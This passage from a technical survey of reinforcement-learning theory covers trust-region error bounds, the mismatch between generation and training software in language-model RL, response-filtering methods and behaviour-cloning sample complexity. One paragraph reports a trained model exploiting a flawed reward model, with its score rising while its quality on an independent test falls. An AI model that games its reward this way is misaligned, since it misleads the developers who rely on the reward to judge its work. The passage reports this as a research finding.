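A variant of the button example shows why. The first press now earns nothing, and the new policy still presses with probability α in the first room but presses at every step once it reaches the second. The old policy visits only the first room, so the average TV² is α², and the surrogate predicts no change. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.0001, the true loss is 0.98. For small α the loss is roughly proportional to α, so no fixed multiple of α² can bound it when α is small enough. The bound of Achiam and colleagues remains valid, with a penalty of 1.98, because ε is a maximum over all states,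 including the second room.

The surrogate's error combines the difference between the policies in one state with their difference in a later state, which the old policy may never reach. The current version of the theorem therefore has two terms, one averaging TV² over the old policy's states and the other over an auxiliary distribution that mixes the two policies. A bound that uses only the old policy's states needs an extra constant that measures how well those states cover the others. In the changed example, no finite constant is enough.

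TV is awkward to optimise because it isn't differentiable where the two policies agree, so Lascu and colleagues bound its square by a smooth penalty. The penalty is the Fisher–Rao distance between squared action probabilities, which for a finite set of actions is proportional to the sum of the squared differences in probability. They prove that the exact update with this penalty never lowers the return, and that the policy converges to an optimal one when it can set each state's action probabilities freely. In standard control tasks, a version that learns from samples did about as well as PPO.

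### Large changes that cost nothing

Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left, and an update makes it pass on the right, which is equally fast. The robot earns 1 at every step, or 0 if it hits the pillar. Both routes have zero advantage, so the performance difference lemma gives a value gap of zero. The worst-state TV is 1 and A_max is 1, so with γ = 0.99 the classical bound guarantees only that the return falls by at most 39,600, although the return can't exceed 100.

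Achiam and colleagues' bound gives the correct answer, because ε is zero when the new policy's average advantage is zero in every state. But TRPO and their algorithm both limit the KL divergence, which is infinite here, so neither would allow the update in a single step.

Large improvements have the same problem. In a task with only one state, a policy could switch from an action that earns 0 at each step to one that earns 1. The surrogate correctly predicts a gain of 100, since the state never changes, but the classical penalty is again 39,600. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) proposes a different constraint that guarantees improvement without limiting the divergence between successive policies.

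Using the lemma directly requires accurate advantages in every state the new policy reaches. If the estimated advantage of passing on the right comes from only a few attempts, a robot that switches completely to that side could hit the pillar many times before the next round of data corrects the estimate. Limiting the size of each update reduces this risk. The classical bound doesn't account for the risk because it assumes exact advantages.

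## Do the guarantees survive for language-model responses of thousands of tokens?

So far, the guarantees are too loose to be useful for responses this long. Language-model training usually gives one undiscounted reward for the whole response, so the number of tokens, H, replaces 1/(1 − γ). The classical penalty therefore grows with H². Researchers have cut the penalty for a 4,096-token response by a factor of several hundred, but it still exceeds the largest improvement the reward allows. Even so, filters based on the same divergences have kept training stable in experiments.

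### Why the two policies differ before any update

Developers usually generate training responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. We call the policy that writes the responses the generating policy and the one that the update changes the training policy. Li and colleagues list three causes of the difference:

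- **Numerical software.** The two programs use different number formats and add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In a 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, an example from *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026).
- **Routing flips.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts score highest. In the example in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a token goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation and to experts 2 and 8 during training.
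- **Delayed updates.** Generation often continues while training changes the weights, so even parts of one response can come from different versions of the model.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared the programs used for generation and training on about 20 million tokens of answers to mathematics problems. With identical weights, about 10% of the routing decisions in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average KL divergence per token was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts. Recording the routes during generation and reusing them in training reduced the mixture-of-experts model's KL divergence to 0.00075.

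Differences of this size can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary generation software with a version that matches the training software bit for bit. With ordinary software, the mixture-of-experts model started getting worse after step 280, and its average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched version, the reward reached 0.753. The average difference in a token's log-probability was small, but for some tokens it was close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

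A common correction reweights each token by the ratio of its probability in the training software to its probability in the generating software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this fixes the distribution of the next token but not that of the partial responses before it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that the model weights that work best in the training software may not work best in the generating software, and that no correction to the update removes this gap. It recommends a more precise number format, which reduces the mismatch at its source.

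### Splitting the surrogate's error into two factors

Let ρ_t be the training policy's probability of token t divided by the generating policy's. The surrogate from the previous section predicts a gain of

G = the average over generated responses of reward × Σ(ρ_t − 1),

and its error is the true value gap minus G. If the error is at most B, then a predicted gain above B guarantees a real one.

Let Ā be the training policy's average advantage after a given partial response. As in the previous section, the error is at most the range of Ā times the TV between the two policies' distributions of partial responses, here added up over the tokens. Li and colleagues limit the range to 4ε for rewards between 0 and 1, where ε is the largest per-token TV, so

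|error| ≤ 4ε × Σ_t (TV over the first t − 1 tokens).

Their bounds differ mainly in how they limit the TV over partial responses. The table applies them to the paper's example of 4,096 tokens, with a largest per-token KL (δ) of 0.0001, a largest per-token TV of 0.005, a trajectory KL of 0.01 and a trajectory TV of 0.05. The last column uses only the KL figures and converts them to TV with Pinsker's inequality.

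| Bound | Limit on the TV over the first t − 1 tokens | Error bound | Error bound from KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | (t − 1)ε, even when this exceeds 1 | 839 | 1,677 |
| Coupling | (t − 1)ε, capped at 1 | 79.9 | 113.8 |
| Pinsker-marginal | √((t − 1)δ/2) | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| Mixed | the trajectory TV | 4.1 | 8.2 |

The classical bound is so large partly because its limit on the TV is 20.5 at the last token, although TV cannot exceed 1. Capping the limit at 1 removes about nine-tenths of the total. The Pinsker-marginal bound adds up the KL before converting it to TV, so its limit grows with the square root of the position and reaches only 0.45 at the last token. The mixed bound uses the data-processing limit, which stays at 0.05 at every position, so it comes to 4 × 4,096 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 4.1.

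The adaptive bound starts from a different formula for the error, which multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything after it:

|error| ≤ 4 Σ_t D_t × min(1, (H − t)ε, √((H − t)δ/2)).

Here D_t is the per-token TV at position t, averaged over the generating policy's responses. A rare routing flip raises ε as much as a common one, but adds little to D_t.

In this example, the adaptive bound is at most 5.8, below the limit of 24.7 that Li and colleagues give. Their limit is the bound's value when every D_t is 0.005. By Pinsker's inequality, a TV of 0.005 at every token requires a trajectory KL of at least 0.2, but the example allows only 0.01.

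### What can an error bound of 4.1 certify?

Li and colleagues' error bound of 4.1 exceeds the largest possible reward, which is 1. They call the classical bound of 1,677 vacuous for that reason, yet describe their own guarantee as non-vacuous. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.05, their bound guarantees only that the average reward falls by no more than 4.05. The trajectory TV alone limits the value gap to 0.05 in either direction.

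The predicted gain G would have to exceed 4.1 to certify an improvement, which it can't in the example. The sum Σ(ρ_t − 1) averages zero over generated responses, so with a reward between 0 and 1, G is at most half the sum's standard deviation. The sum's terms are uncorrelated, so its variance is the total of the average per-token chi-squared divergences. When the ratios are close to 1, chi-squared is about twice the KL, so the variance is about 0.02 and G is at most 0.07. Allowing ratios far from 1 raises the limit only to 0.09.

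Since the value gap is at most 0.05 and G is at most 0.09, the error is at most 0.14, about 29 times smaller than the mixed bound. If every token makes a small, independent contribution, the error is at most about 0.005.

Some of the excess comes from the factor of two discussed in the first section. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the advantages after any partial response have a range of at most 1, not 2, so Ā lies between −ε and ε. This halves every bound in the table, but 2.05 is still too large. The mixed bound is 4Hε times the trajectory TV, and G can't be much larger than that TV, so the bound is useful only when 4Hε is below roughly 1. For 4,096 tokens, the per-token TV must be below about 0.00006, or 0.00012 with the better constant.

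The adaptive bound can do better when the policies differ at only a few late tokens. If they differ only in the last ten tokens, with a TV of 0.005 at each, the bound limits the error to 0.003, while G can be as high as 0.05. The bound would then certify most possible improvements. If they differ only in the first ten tokens instead, the bound is 0.09 and cannot certify any improvement.

The example also assumes much smaller differences than those measured. Its trajectory KL of 0.01 is an average of 0.0000024 per token, while Ma and colleagues found averages about 260 and 630 times as high before any update. Over 4,096 tokens, their averages add up to a KL of 2.6 for the ordinary model and 6.3 for the mixture-of-experts model. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then only guarantees that the trajectory TV is at most 0.96 and 0.999, respectively, so even the simple bound on the value gap is almost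 useless.

### Dropping whole responses

PPO's ratio clipping doesn't protect against large numerical differences. If the generating policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the training policy gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. (Li and colleagues' example swaps these probabilities by mistake, which would give a ratio of 1/900.) If the response scored below average, the clipped objective keeps the full ratio, and one token produces a gradient hundreds of times too large.

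Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, instead computes the exact KL at every token from the stored probabilities and drops the whole response if the largest value exceeds a threshold. It still divides the gradient by the full number of responses, so dropped responses count as zero.

They tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. They evaluated the model on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 attempts per problem.

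| Rule for keeping a response | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Per-token PPO clipping | Mismatch grew and the score fell |
| Largest per-token KL at most 0.05 | Stable, with a steadily improving score |
| Average per-token KL at most 0.001 | Stable, with a steadily improving score |
| Largest at most 0.1 | Failed |
| Average at most 0.002 | Failed |
| Largest at most 0.1 and average at most 0.002 | Succeeded |

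The theory doesn't explain these results. The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the per-token KL in the numerical example. At that threshold, without a separate limit on the trajectory TV, the paper's smallest error bound is about 2,600.

The guarantee also requires the per-token KL to be below the threshold after every partial response that the generating policy could produce, including those that never appear in the data. The filter can't enforce this condition. The revised paper explains that the filter is redundant if the condition holds, because it never drops anything, and that the error bound is invalid if the condition fails. The filtered surrogate can then be far from the full one even when the filter drops very few responses.

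Li and colleagues therefore use the filter for two other purposes, to test the condition and to remove responses that would destabilise the gradient. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, but a single dropped response shows that the condition is false, so 70% can only be a practical warning level. Even a rate of 100% doesn't prove the condition, because a large difference may occur only after a rare partial response.

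They also offer a guarantee that doesn't need the condition:

value gap ≥ G_kept − B_kept − r − trajectory TV.

G_kept is the predicted gain from the kept responses, B_kept is a bound on its error, and r is the fraction dropped. The right-hand side is at most −r, because the true gain from the kept responses is at most the trajectory TV and G_kept exceeds that gain by at most B_kept. The inequality can therefore limit a loss but can't certify an improvement.

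Long responses are also more likely to fail the test on the largest KL. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter keeps 90% of 1,000-token responses, 66% of 4,096-token responses and 19% of 16,384-token responses. This could discourage long chains of reasoning. One alternative in the paper averages |ρ_t − 1| over the response and keeps the response if the average is below a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10, which corresponds to an average per-token TV of roughly 0.015 to 0.05.

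*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also keeps or drops each sequence as a whole, and trains on tasks with up to 50 actions and 16,384 tokens. Training stayed stable with this rule but collapsed when the filter removed individual tokens. Removing one token's contribution to the gradient leaves the later tokens in the data, even though they were generated conditional on it.

### Average against maximum divergence

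Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep the filter at the level of tokens but change what it measures. They prove two bounds on the surrogate's error. For rewards between 0 and 1, these are:

- 2H(H − 1)ε², which uses the largest per-token TV and gives the same 839 in the 4,096-token example
- 4S, where S is the sum of the per-token TVs over a response, averaged over generated responses

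The average-based bound grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of tokens. In the example, S is between 0.05 and 4.5, so the bound is between 0.2 and 18.

However, the average-based bound can never certify an improvement. Each token adds at most its average TV to the predicted gain G, so G is at most S, the sum of those averages, and the lower bound G − 4S is never positive. This holds for any pair of policies and any length. The bound using the maximum TV can certify small enough updates because it is quadratic in the TV. Qi and colleagues present the average form as the better match for per-token control. Controlling S limits the error but doesn't guarantee that the update helps.

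They argue that in practice PPO's ratio is a poor measure of TV. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, even though the probability has changed by only 0.0099. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, it has changed by 0.19, but the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping range.

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) directly compares the sampled token's probabilities under the old and new policies. It blocks an update if the probabilities already differ by more than a threshold and the update would push them further apart. This difference is the TV that remains after merging all the other tokens into one outcome, so by the data-processing inequality it never exceeds the full per-token TV. The difference can miss changes among the merged tokens, but a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about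 the same.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. DPPO did, while methods with no limit on the update collapsed. DPPO also collapsed when they measured the divergence from the training software's version of the old policy instead of from the policy that generated the responses. The matched-software experiments also support measuring from the generating policy. In a GRPO run that took the old probabilities from the training software, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps while the estimated KL barely moved, because the estimate left out the difference between the training and generation software.

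They also found that blocking only the updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a below-average response was enough to stabilise training. These were at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. This is a reason to monitor the largest differences, even though the paper's preferred bound uses the average.

In five larger experiments, with responses of up to 8,000 or 16,384 tokens, DPPO improved faster than GRPO with ratio clipping and ended with higher rewards. On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without route recording outperformed the other methods with route recording. The TV thresholds were 0.15 and 0.2, at least 30 times the largest per-token TV in the 4,096-token example, so no improvement guarantee applied here either.

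Limiting TV also didn't prevent the model from exploiting a flawed reward. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on scores from a reward model. Between steps 150 and 450, the trained model's score rose from 51 to 70, but its results on a separate test of answer quality got worse. At step 150, it won 80.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on that test, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training.

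Li and colleagues argue that per-token filters can't work in principle because they leave the two policies as far apart as before. Dropping a whole response doesn't change the policies either, so this argument doesn't show which kind of filter is better. The per-token methods that failed in Li's experiments use different measures from DPPO, the per-token method that succeeded for Qi and colleagues. A fair test would compare whole-response filtering with DPPO on the same model and data.

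*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* keeps per-token limits but varies them with position. Its error bound multiplies the average TV at each token by the sum of the limits on all later tokens. A difference at the start of a response therefore adds more to the bound than the same difference near the end, which suggests stricter limits for early tokens.

### Fewer steps in multi-turn coding

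The horizon can be very short if we count each turn of a conversation as one step. *COBALT* does this for programming tasks in which a model writes a program, receives the result of a failed test and tries again. A reference model first produces conversations of up to three turns. The model in training then writes only the next program from a recorded point in one of them, and is rewarded for that program alone. This takes less computation than generating complete conversations after every update, but the recorded conversations may differ from those the model in training would produce.

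The paper's theorem assumes that, at every point in every conversation, the KL between the new model's and the reference model's distributions over the next program is at most η. If so, the best policy for the recorded conversations has an average reward per turn at most 2√2(T + 1)√η below that of the best policy for complete conversations, where T is the number of turns. The proof bounds the advantage by T, converts KL to TV with Pinsker's inequality, and adds the changes in the two objectives.

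Comparing the two objectives directly gives a smaller bound. They use the same policy and differ only in the distribution of conversations, and at turn t the total variation distance between those distributions is at most (t − 1)√(η/2). Averaging over turns and allowing for the error at both policies limits the loss to (T − 1)√(η/2). With three turns and η = 0.0005, this is 0.03, while the published bound is 0.25.

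The figure of 0.0005 comes from the KL measured in training, which stayed below that level in all four runs, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001. But the training software averages this KL over tokens by default, while η covers a whole response of up to 6,144 tokens. At 0.0005 per token, a 6,144-token response would have a KL of about 3.1, and both bounds would exceed the full range of the reward. The measured KL is also an average over the data, not a maximum over every possible conversation.

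In two of the runs, the conversations came from a version of the model that had already received extra training, rather than from the model being trained. If the KL penalty compares a model with its own starting point, as is usual in GRPO, a small value doesn't show that the model is close to the one that produced the conversations. These two runs worked at least as well as the others on LiveCodeBench, a test of new programming problems. In these two runs, the success rate after eight revisions rose from 22.7% to 31.7% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 38.5% for another. Starting from the versions with extra training gave 31.2% and 37.9%.

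## Does imitating a deterministic expert cost the square of the horizon?

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state. Under the classical analysis of behaviour cloning, the loss from imitating such an expert can grow with the square of the horizon H. A newer analysis removes one factor of H for learners that use the same policy at every step, but the bound is still quadratic in H when the learner needs a separate policy for each step.

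### The classical analysis and DAgger

Suppose the learner sees n demonstrations and chooses from a set of policies Π that includes the expert's. Behaviour cloning in its simplest form picks the policy that disagrees with the fewest recorded actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction of at most about

ε = log(|Π|/δ)/n

of the steps, measured on the expert's states. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the set. A value of 10 for log(|Π|/δ) corresponds, for example, to 220 policies and a 1% chance of failure.

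The second half of the argument comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010). The trajectory TV is at most Hε, so the value gap is at most RHε = RH log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, R = H and the bound grows as H². With 100 steps and log(|Π|/δ) = 10, the bound requires 20,000 demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 5 out of 100.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger as a way around this. In each round, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would take, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. The learner can use any no-regret online learning method, meaning one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy. Under some further assumptions, Ross and colleagues prove that such a method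 must find a policy that does well on the states it reaches itself.

The value of these labels depends on how much a mistake costs. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most that a single wrong action can lower the expected return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In symbols, it is the largest value of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, where Q is the expected return from taking an action and then following the expert. It is 0 if no action is worse than the expert's. The performance difference lemma gives

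value gap ≤ μ × the expected number of disagreements per episode,

where we count disagreements on the learner's own states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expert can repair any mistake at the next step without further loss, μ is at most 1. If a mistake can lose all later reward, μ can be as large as R.

Multi-turn coding has a low μ because a wrong program at one turn doesn't prevent a correct one at the next. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) calls this property one-step recoverability and uses it to bound the value gap by the sum over turns of the L1 distance between the expert's and learner's action distributions. If the expert is optimal, its advantages lie between −1 and 0, a range of 1, so the bound holds with half the L1 distance.

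For DAgger with n labelled episodes, the loss is at most about μH log|Π|/n. In the example above, with μ = 1 and ignoring constant factors, DAgger needs about 200 labelled episodes instead of 20,000 demonstrations. Interaction with the expert therefore seemed to reduce the number of episodes needed by a factor of H.

### The probability of ever disagreeing

The classical analysis counts the steps at which the learner disagrees with the expert. Counting the episodes that contain at least one disagreement gives a much tighter bound. If q is the probability that the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in an episode, then the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is exactly q. The value of q is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the states.

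To prove the first claim, call a trajectory matching if every action in it is the one the expert would take. The learner's probability of a matching trajectory is the expert's probability of it times the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions, so it is never larger than the expert's. The expert produces only matching trajectories, so the TV is their total probability under the expert minus their total probability under the learner, which is 1 − (1 − q) = q.

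For the second claim, we let the expert act and, in each state, draw an action from the learner without carrying it out. The probability that the learner agrees throughout a given trajectory is the same product as before. Averaging this product over the expert's trajectories gives the learner's total probability of matching trajectories, which is 1 − q, so the probability of at least one disagreement is again q. Until the first disagreement, the two policies have the same history, so it doesn't matter which of them is acting.

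In the earlier example of a learner that drives off the road and never returns, the per-step TV averages 0.01 on the expert's states and 0.37 on the learner's. The probability of at least one disagreement is 0.634 on either set of states.

The value gap is therefore at most R × q, and we can estimate q from the expert's demonstrations alone. The shift from the expert's states to the learner's adds no factor of H.

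### How many demonstrations does cloning need?

If every policy in Π is deterministic, cloning returns one that matches all n demonstrations. A policy with disagreement probability q matches them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). Adding this up over the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy with q above log(|Π|/δ)/n matches every demonstration. Hence

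value gap ≤ R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Foster and colleagues prove this result up to a constant factor. In the running example, 200 demonstrations now guarantee a loss of at most 5, even if the learner can never recover from a mistake.

The classical bound is larger because its two steps are tight in different situations. Suppose two learners each disagree with the expert at 0.1% of steps in 100-step episodes. One disagrees at every step of 1 episode in 1,000, and the other at a single step of 1 episode in 10. With 100 demonstrations, the first learner has a 90% chance of matching all of them but can lose reward in only 0.1% of episodes. The second can lose reward in 10% of episodes, but its chance of matching all the demonstrations is 0.003%. The classical bound combines the first learner's chance of matching the demonstrations with the second learner's potential loss.

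Most learners in practice give probabilities to actions, and developers train them with the log loss, which is the sum of −log π(a|s) over the recorded steps. Because the environment's probabilities cancel, minimising this loss makes the recorded trajectories as likely as possible, so log-loss cloning estimates the expert's whole trajectory distribution. Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

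Hel² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n,

where Hel² is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions.

The proof uses the square root of the ratio of a policy's trajectory probability to the expert's. This quantity averages 1 − Hel²/2 over the expert's trajectories, so its product over n demonstrations averages (1 − Hel²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n Hel²/2). Cloning selects the policy over the expert's only if this product is at least 1, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most e^(−n Hel²/2). Summing this bound over the policies in Π gives the result.

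The remaining step is to turn Hellinger distance into a bound on reward. The generic route uses TV ≤ Hel, which holds for any two distributions. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert is deterministic,

value gap ≤ 4R × Hel².

The constant 4 can be replaced by 1. Let w be the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions along one of the expert's trajectories. The average of w is 1 − q, where q is the trajectory TV, and Hel² is 2 minus twice the average of √w. The average of √w is at most √(1 − q), which is at most 1 − q/2, so Hel² is at least q. The value gap is at most R × q, so it is also at most R × Hel².

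The table shows the resulting bounds when log(|Π|/δ) = 10.

| Route | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical per-step analysis, H = 100 | R | 0.01R |
| Hellinger, with the generic TV ≤ Hel | 0.14R | 0.014R |
| Hellinger, with the theorem of Foster and colleagues | 0.08R | 0.0008R |
| Hellinger, with the constant 1 | 0.02R | 0.0002R |
| Direct count, deterministic policies only | 0.01R | 0.0001R |

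With 100 times as much data, the generic bound falls by a factor of 10 and the direct theorem's bound by a factor of 100. Every row of the table starts from the same inequality, value gap ≤ R × TV, so the generic bound is looser because of the conversion between Hellinger distance and TV. The square root in that conversion is right for two nearly fair coins, where the squared Hellinger distance is close to the square of the TV. For a deterministic expert, the squared Hellinger distance lies between q and 2q, so taking its square root gives a bound of order √q, which is much larger than q when q is small.

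### One policy for all steps or a separate one for each

log|Π| can still depend on the horizon. Take an environment with 50 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, where the reward at each step is at most 1. If the expert's action depends only on the state, there are 4⁵⁰ possible policies, and about 1,500 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 5 with 99% probability. If the action can also depend on the step, there are 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies, and the same guarantee takes about 139,000 demonstrations.

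This difference reconciles the result with a lower bound that seems to contradict it. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, even if the expert is deterministic, for any learner there is an environment in which the loss is at least a constant times |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate, so it is optimal in their setting. But their expert can behave differently at every step, so the learner can't use the expert's action in a state at step 3 to infer its action in the same state at step 4.

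A simple environment shows where H² comes from. Each step draws a new state at random, with probability 1/N for each rare state and the remaining probability on one common state. In a rare state, any action other than the expert's ends all further reward. A particular rare state at a particular step is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, and the learner must then guess. The learner therefore has to guess about 0.37|S|H/N times per episode on average. A wrong guess loses about half the episode's reward on average, or H/2, so the expected loss is proportional to |S|H²/N.

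If the expert's action depends only on the state, not on the time step, each demonstration gives the learner H chances to see a rare state instead of one. For 37% of the rare states to be missing from the data, each must be H times rarer. This makes the expected loss H times smaller, proportional to |S|H/N.

Letting the learner act and query the expert doesn't help in this environment, because the learner can't make the rare states come up more often. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that DAgger can't improve on cloning in the worst case. Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help in their setting. They give an algorithm that copies the expert in states it has seen and, in other states, chooses actions that bring its state distribution close to the expert's. Its loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

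DAgger does help when μ is small and each step has its own policy. The table compares the bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Here k is the logarithm of the number of policies available at a single step.

| Learner | Log-loss cloning | DAgger with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy at every step | Hk/n | μHk/n |
| Separate policy for each step | H²k/n | μHk/n |

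Most practical learners are in the first row, because one neural network chooses the action at every step. A language model, for example, uses the same weights for every token, and ordinary next-token training is log-loss cloning of the training text. If the model copies a teacher that always picks its most likely token, and the reward is pass-or-fail, R = 1 and the length of the response affects the bound only through log|Π|. Training text usually comes from sources that choose at random, which the next section covers.

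### When does asking the expert help?

Querying the expert for labels can be useless even when μ = 1 and the policy is the same at every step. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues described earlier shows this with two experts who differ only in a rare state that the episode never leaves. Each wrong action in that state loses only 1 in reward, but any learner with n episodes, with or without queries, has an expected loss of at least a constant times H/n. Log-loss cloning achieves this rate, so no interactive method can improve on it by more than a constant factor for every set of policies.

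A learner can do better by seeking out informative states. Foster and colleagues add a state that the expert never visits, where the expert's answer identifies which of the two experts it is. A learner that goes there deliberately needs only a few episodes to identify the expert. DAgger's loss is still of order H/n because it queries the expert only in states that its current imitation reaches.

These comparisons charge the same price for labelling one state as for labelling a whole episode. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their version of DAgger, called STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode, and asks for a single label. They prove that after N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

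value gap ≤ μH (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N.

In the running example with 220 policies, δ = 1% and μ = 1, STAGGER needs about 300 labels to keep the loss to at most 5. Cloning needs 200 demonstrations of 100 steps, or 20,000 recorded actions. STAGGER is therefore cheaper unless a label costs more than about 70 times as much as a recorded action. The saving disappears as μ approaches R.

Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps per episode. The experts were neural networks they had already trained. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states, although the gains were smaller on the two easier tasks. A neural network can easily label any state, while a person may find it harder to label an isolated state than to demonstrate a whole task. The paper also gives a version that begins with recorded demonstrations, discards every policy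 that is inconsistent with them, and then asks for labels. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of either data source alone.

### Experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested whether the return lost by cloning grows with the horizon. In each task, they recorded n episodes from a neural network expert and used them to train a new network of the same design with the log loss. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at about 1 as the horizon changed.

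| Task | What the learner does | Effect of a longer horizon on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated walking figure | Almost none |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari game with 9 possible actions | Slightly lower loss |
| Car | Steers around obstacles to a goal | Slightly higher loss |
| Dyck | Closes a sequence of brackets in the right order | Higher loss |

In Walker2d and BeamRider, the horizon H ranged from 50 to 500 steps. If the loss had grown in proportion to H, it would have been ten times as large at 500 steps as at 50. Results in BeamRider plausibly improved because longer episodes contain more recorded actions.

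The language task used small transformers and gave a reward of 1 for a valid bracket sequence and 0 otherwise. The loss grew with length even though R stayed at 1. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, so that the learner needs a larger set of policies. They support this by showing that a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights also grew with length, and grew much less in the car task. The measure is only a rough proxy for log|Π|, so the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

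BeamRider is a closer test of the theorem than Walker2d. Walker2d's actions are continuous, so a learner that adds even a little random variation to its actions almost never matches the expert exactly. The trajectory TV is then 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a result that cloning a deterministic expert with the log loss can fail in continuous settings, which a later section covers. The Walker2d result must therefore depend on something else, such as the walking figure's ability to tolerate small errors. Training with squared error instead of the log loss gave similar results in Walker2d and the car task.

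### Demonstrations that contain mistakes

The results so far assume that the demonstrations record exactly what the expert would do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must match a clean expert but observes only a noisy version of it. At each step, with probability η, the noisy expert replaces the clean expert's action with a random one.

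Cloning can then need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the clean expert is deterministic and the learner knows the noise distribution. Suppose an episode can never recover from a wrong action. A demonstration shows the right action at the last step only if all the earlier actions were clean, which happens with probability about (1 − η)ᴴ. With η = 0.2 and 100 steps, that is about 1 in 5 billion demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method using only recorded demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

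A learner that queries the noisy expert avoids the problem, because it can follow the right course itself and ask what to do when it arrives. The answer at each state is still right at least 80% of the time, so a few answers are enough to find the right action. For a deterministic clean expert, the paper gives an algorithm that needs about

log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²)

labelled episodes, up to a constant factor, to bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean expert down to ε. Here α is an upper limit on the noise level, and ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The formula requires α(1 + ρ) to be below 1, so that the clean action remains the most likely one. With log|Π| = 10, ε = 0.05, α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, it gives about 330. The horizon doesn't appear, and the learner doesn't need to know the noise distribution.

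The experiments tested this on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out its intermediate results. With a clean expert, cloning learned fastest. The noisy expert made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first error. With this expert, the new method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and two versions of on-policy distillation, a standard method in which a teacher model scores the student's own responses, learned nothing after more than a million interactions. The main difference between the new method and standard distillation is that the student always writes its most likely token during training instead of sampling.

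In a second test, a 270-million-parameter student learned from a 1-billion-parameter teacher on school mathematics problems. The clean teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems, while the noisy one sampled its tokens so randomly that it solved none. Only one version of the new method learned anything useful from the noisy teacher. With the clean teacher, all the methods that queried it did much better than cloning. The theorem for deterministic experts gives no reason to expect this, but the clean teacher also chose its tokens at random, and the student may have been too small to match it.

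## What changes when the expert acts at random or cannot be matched exactly?

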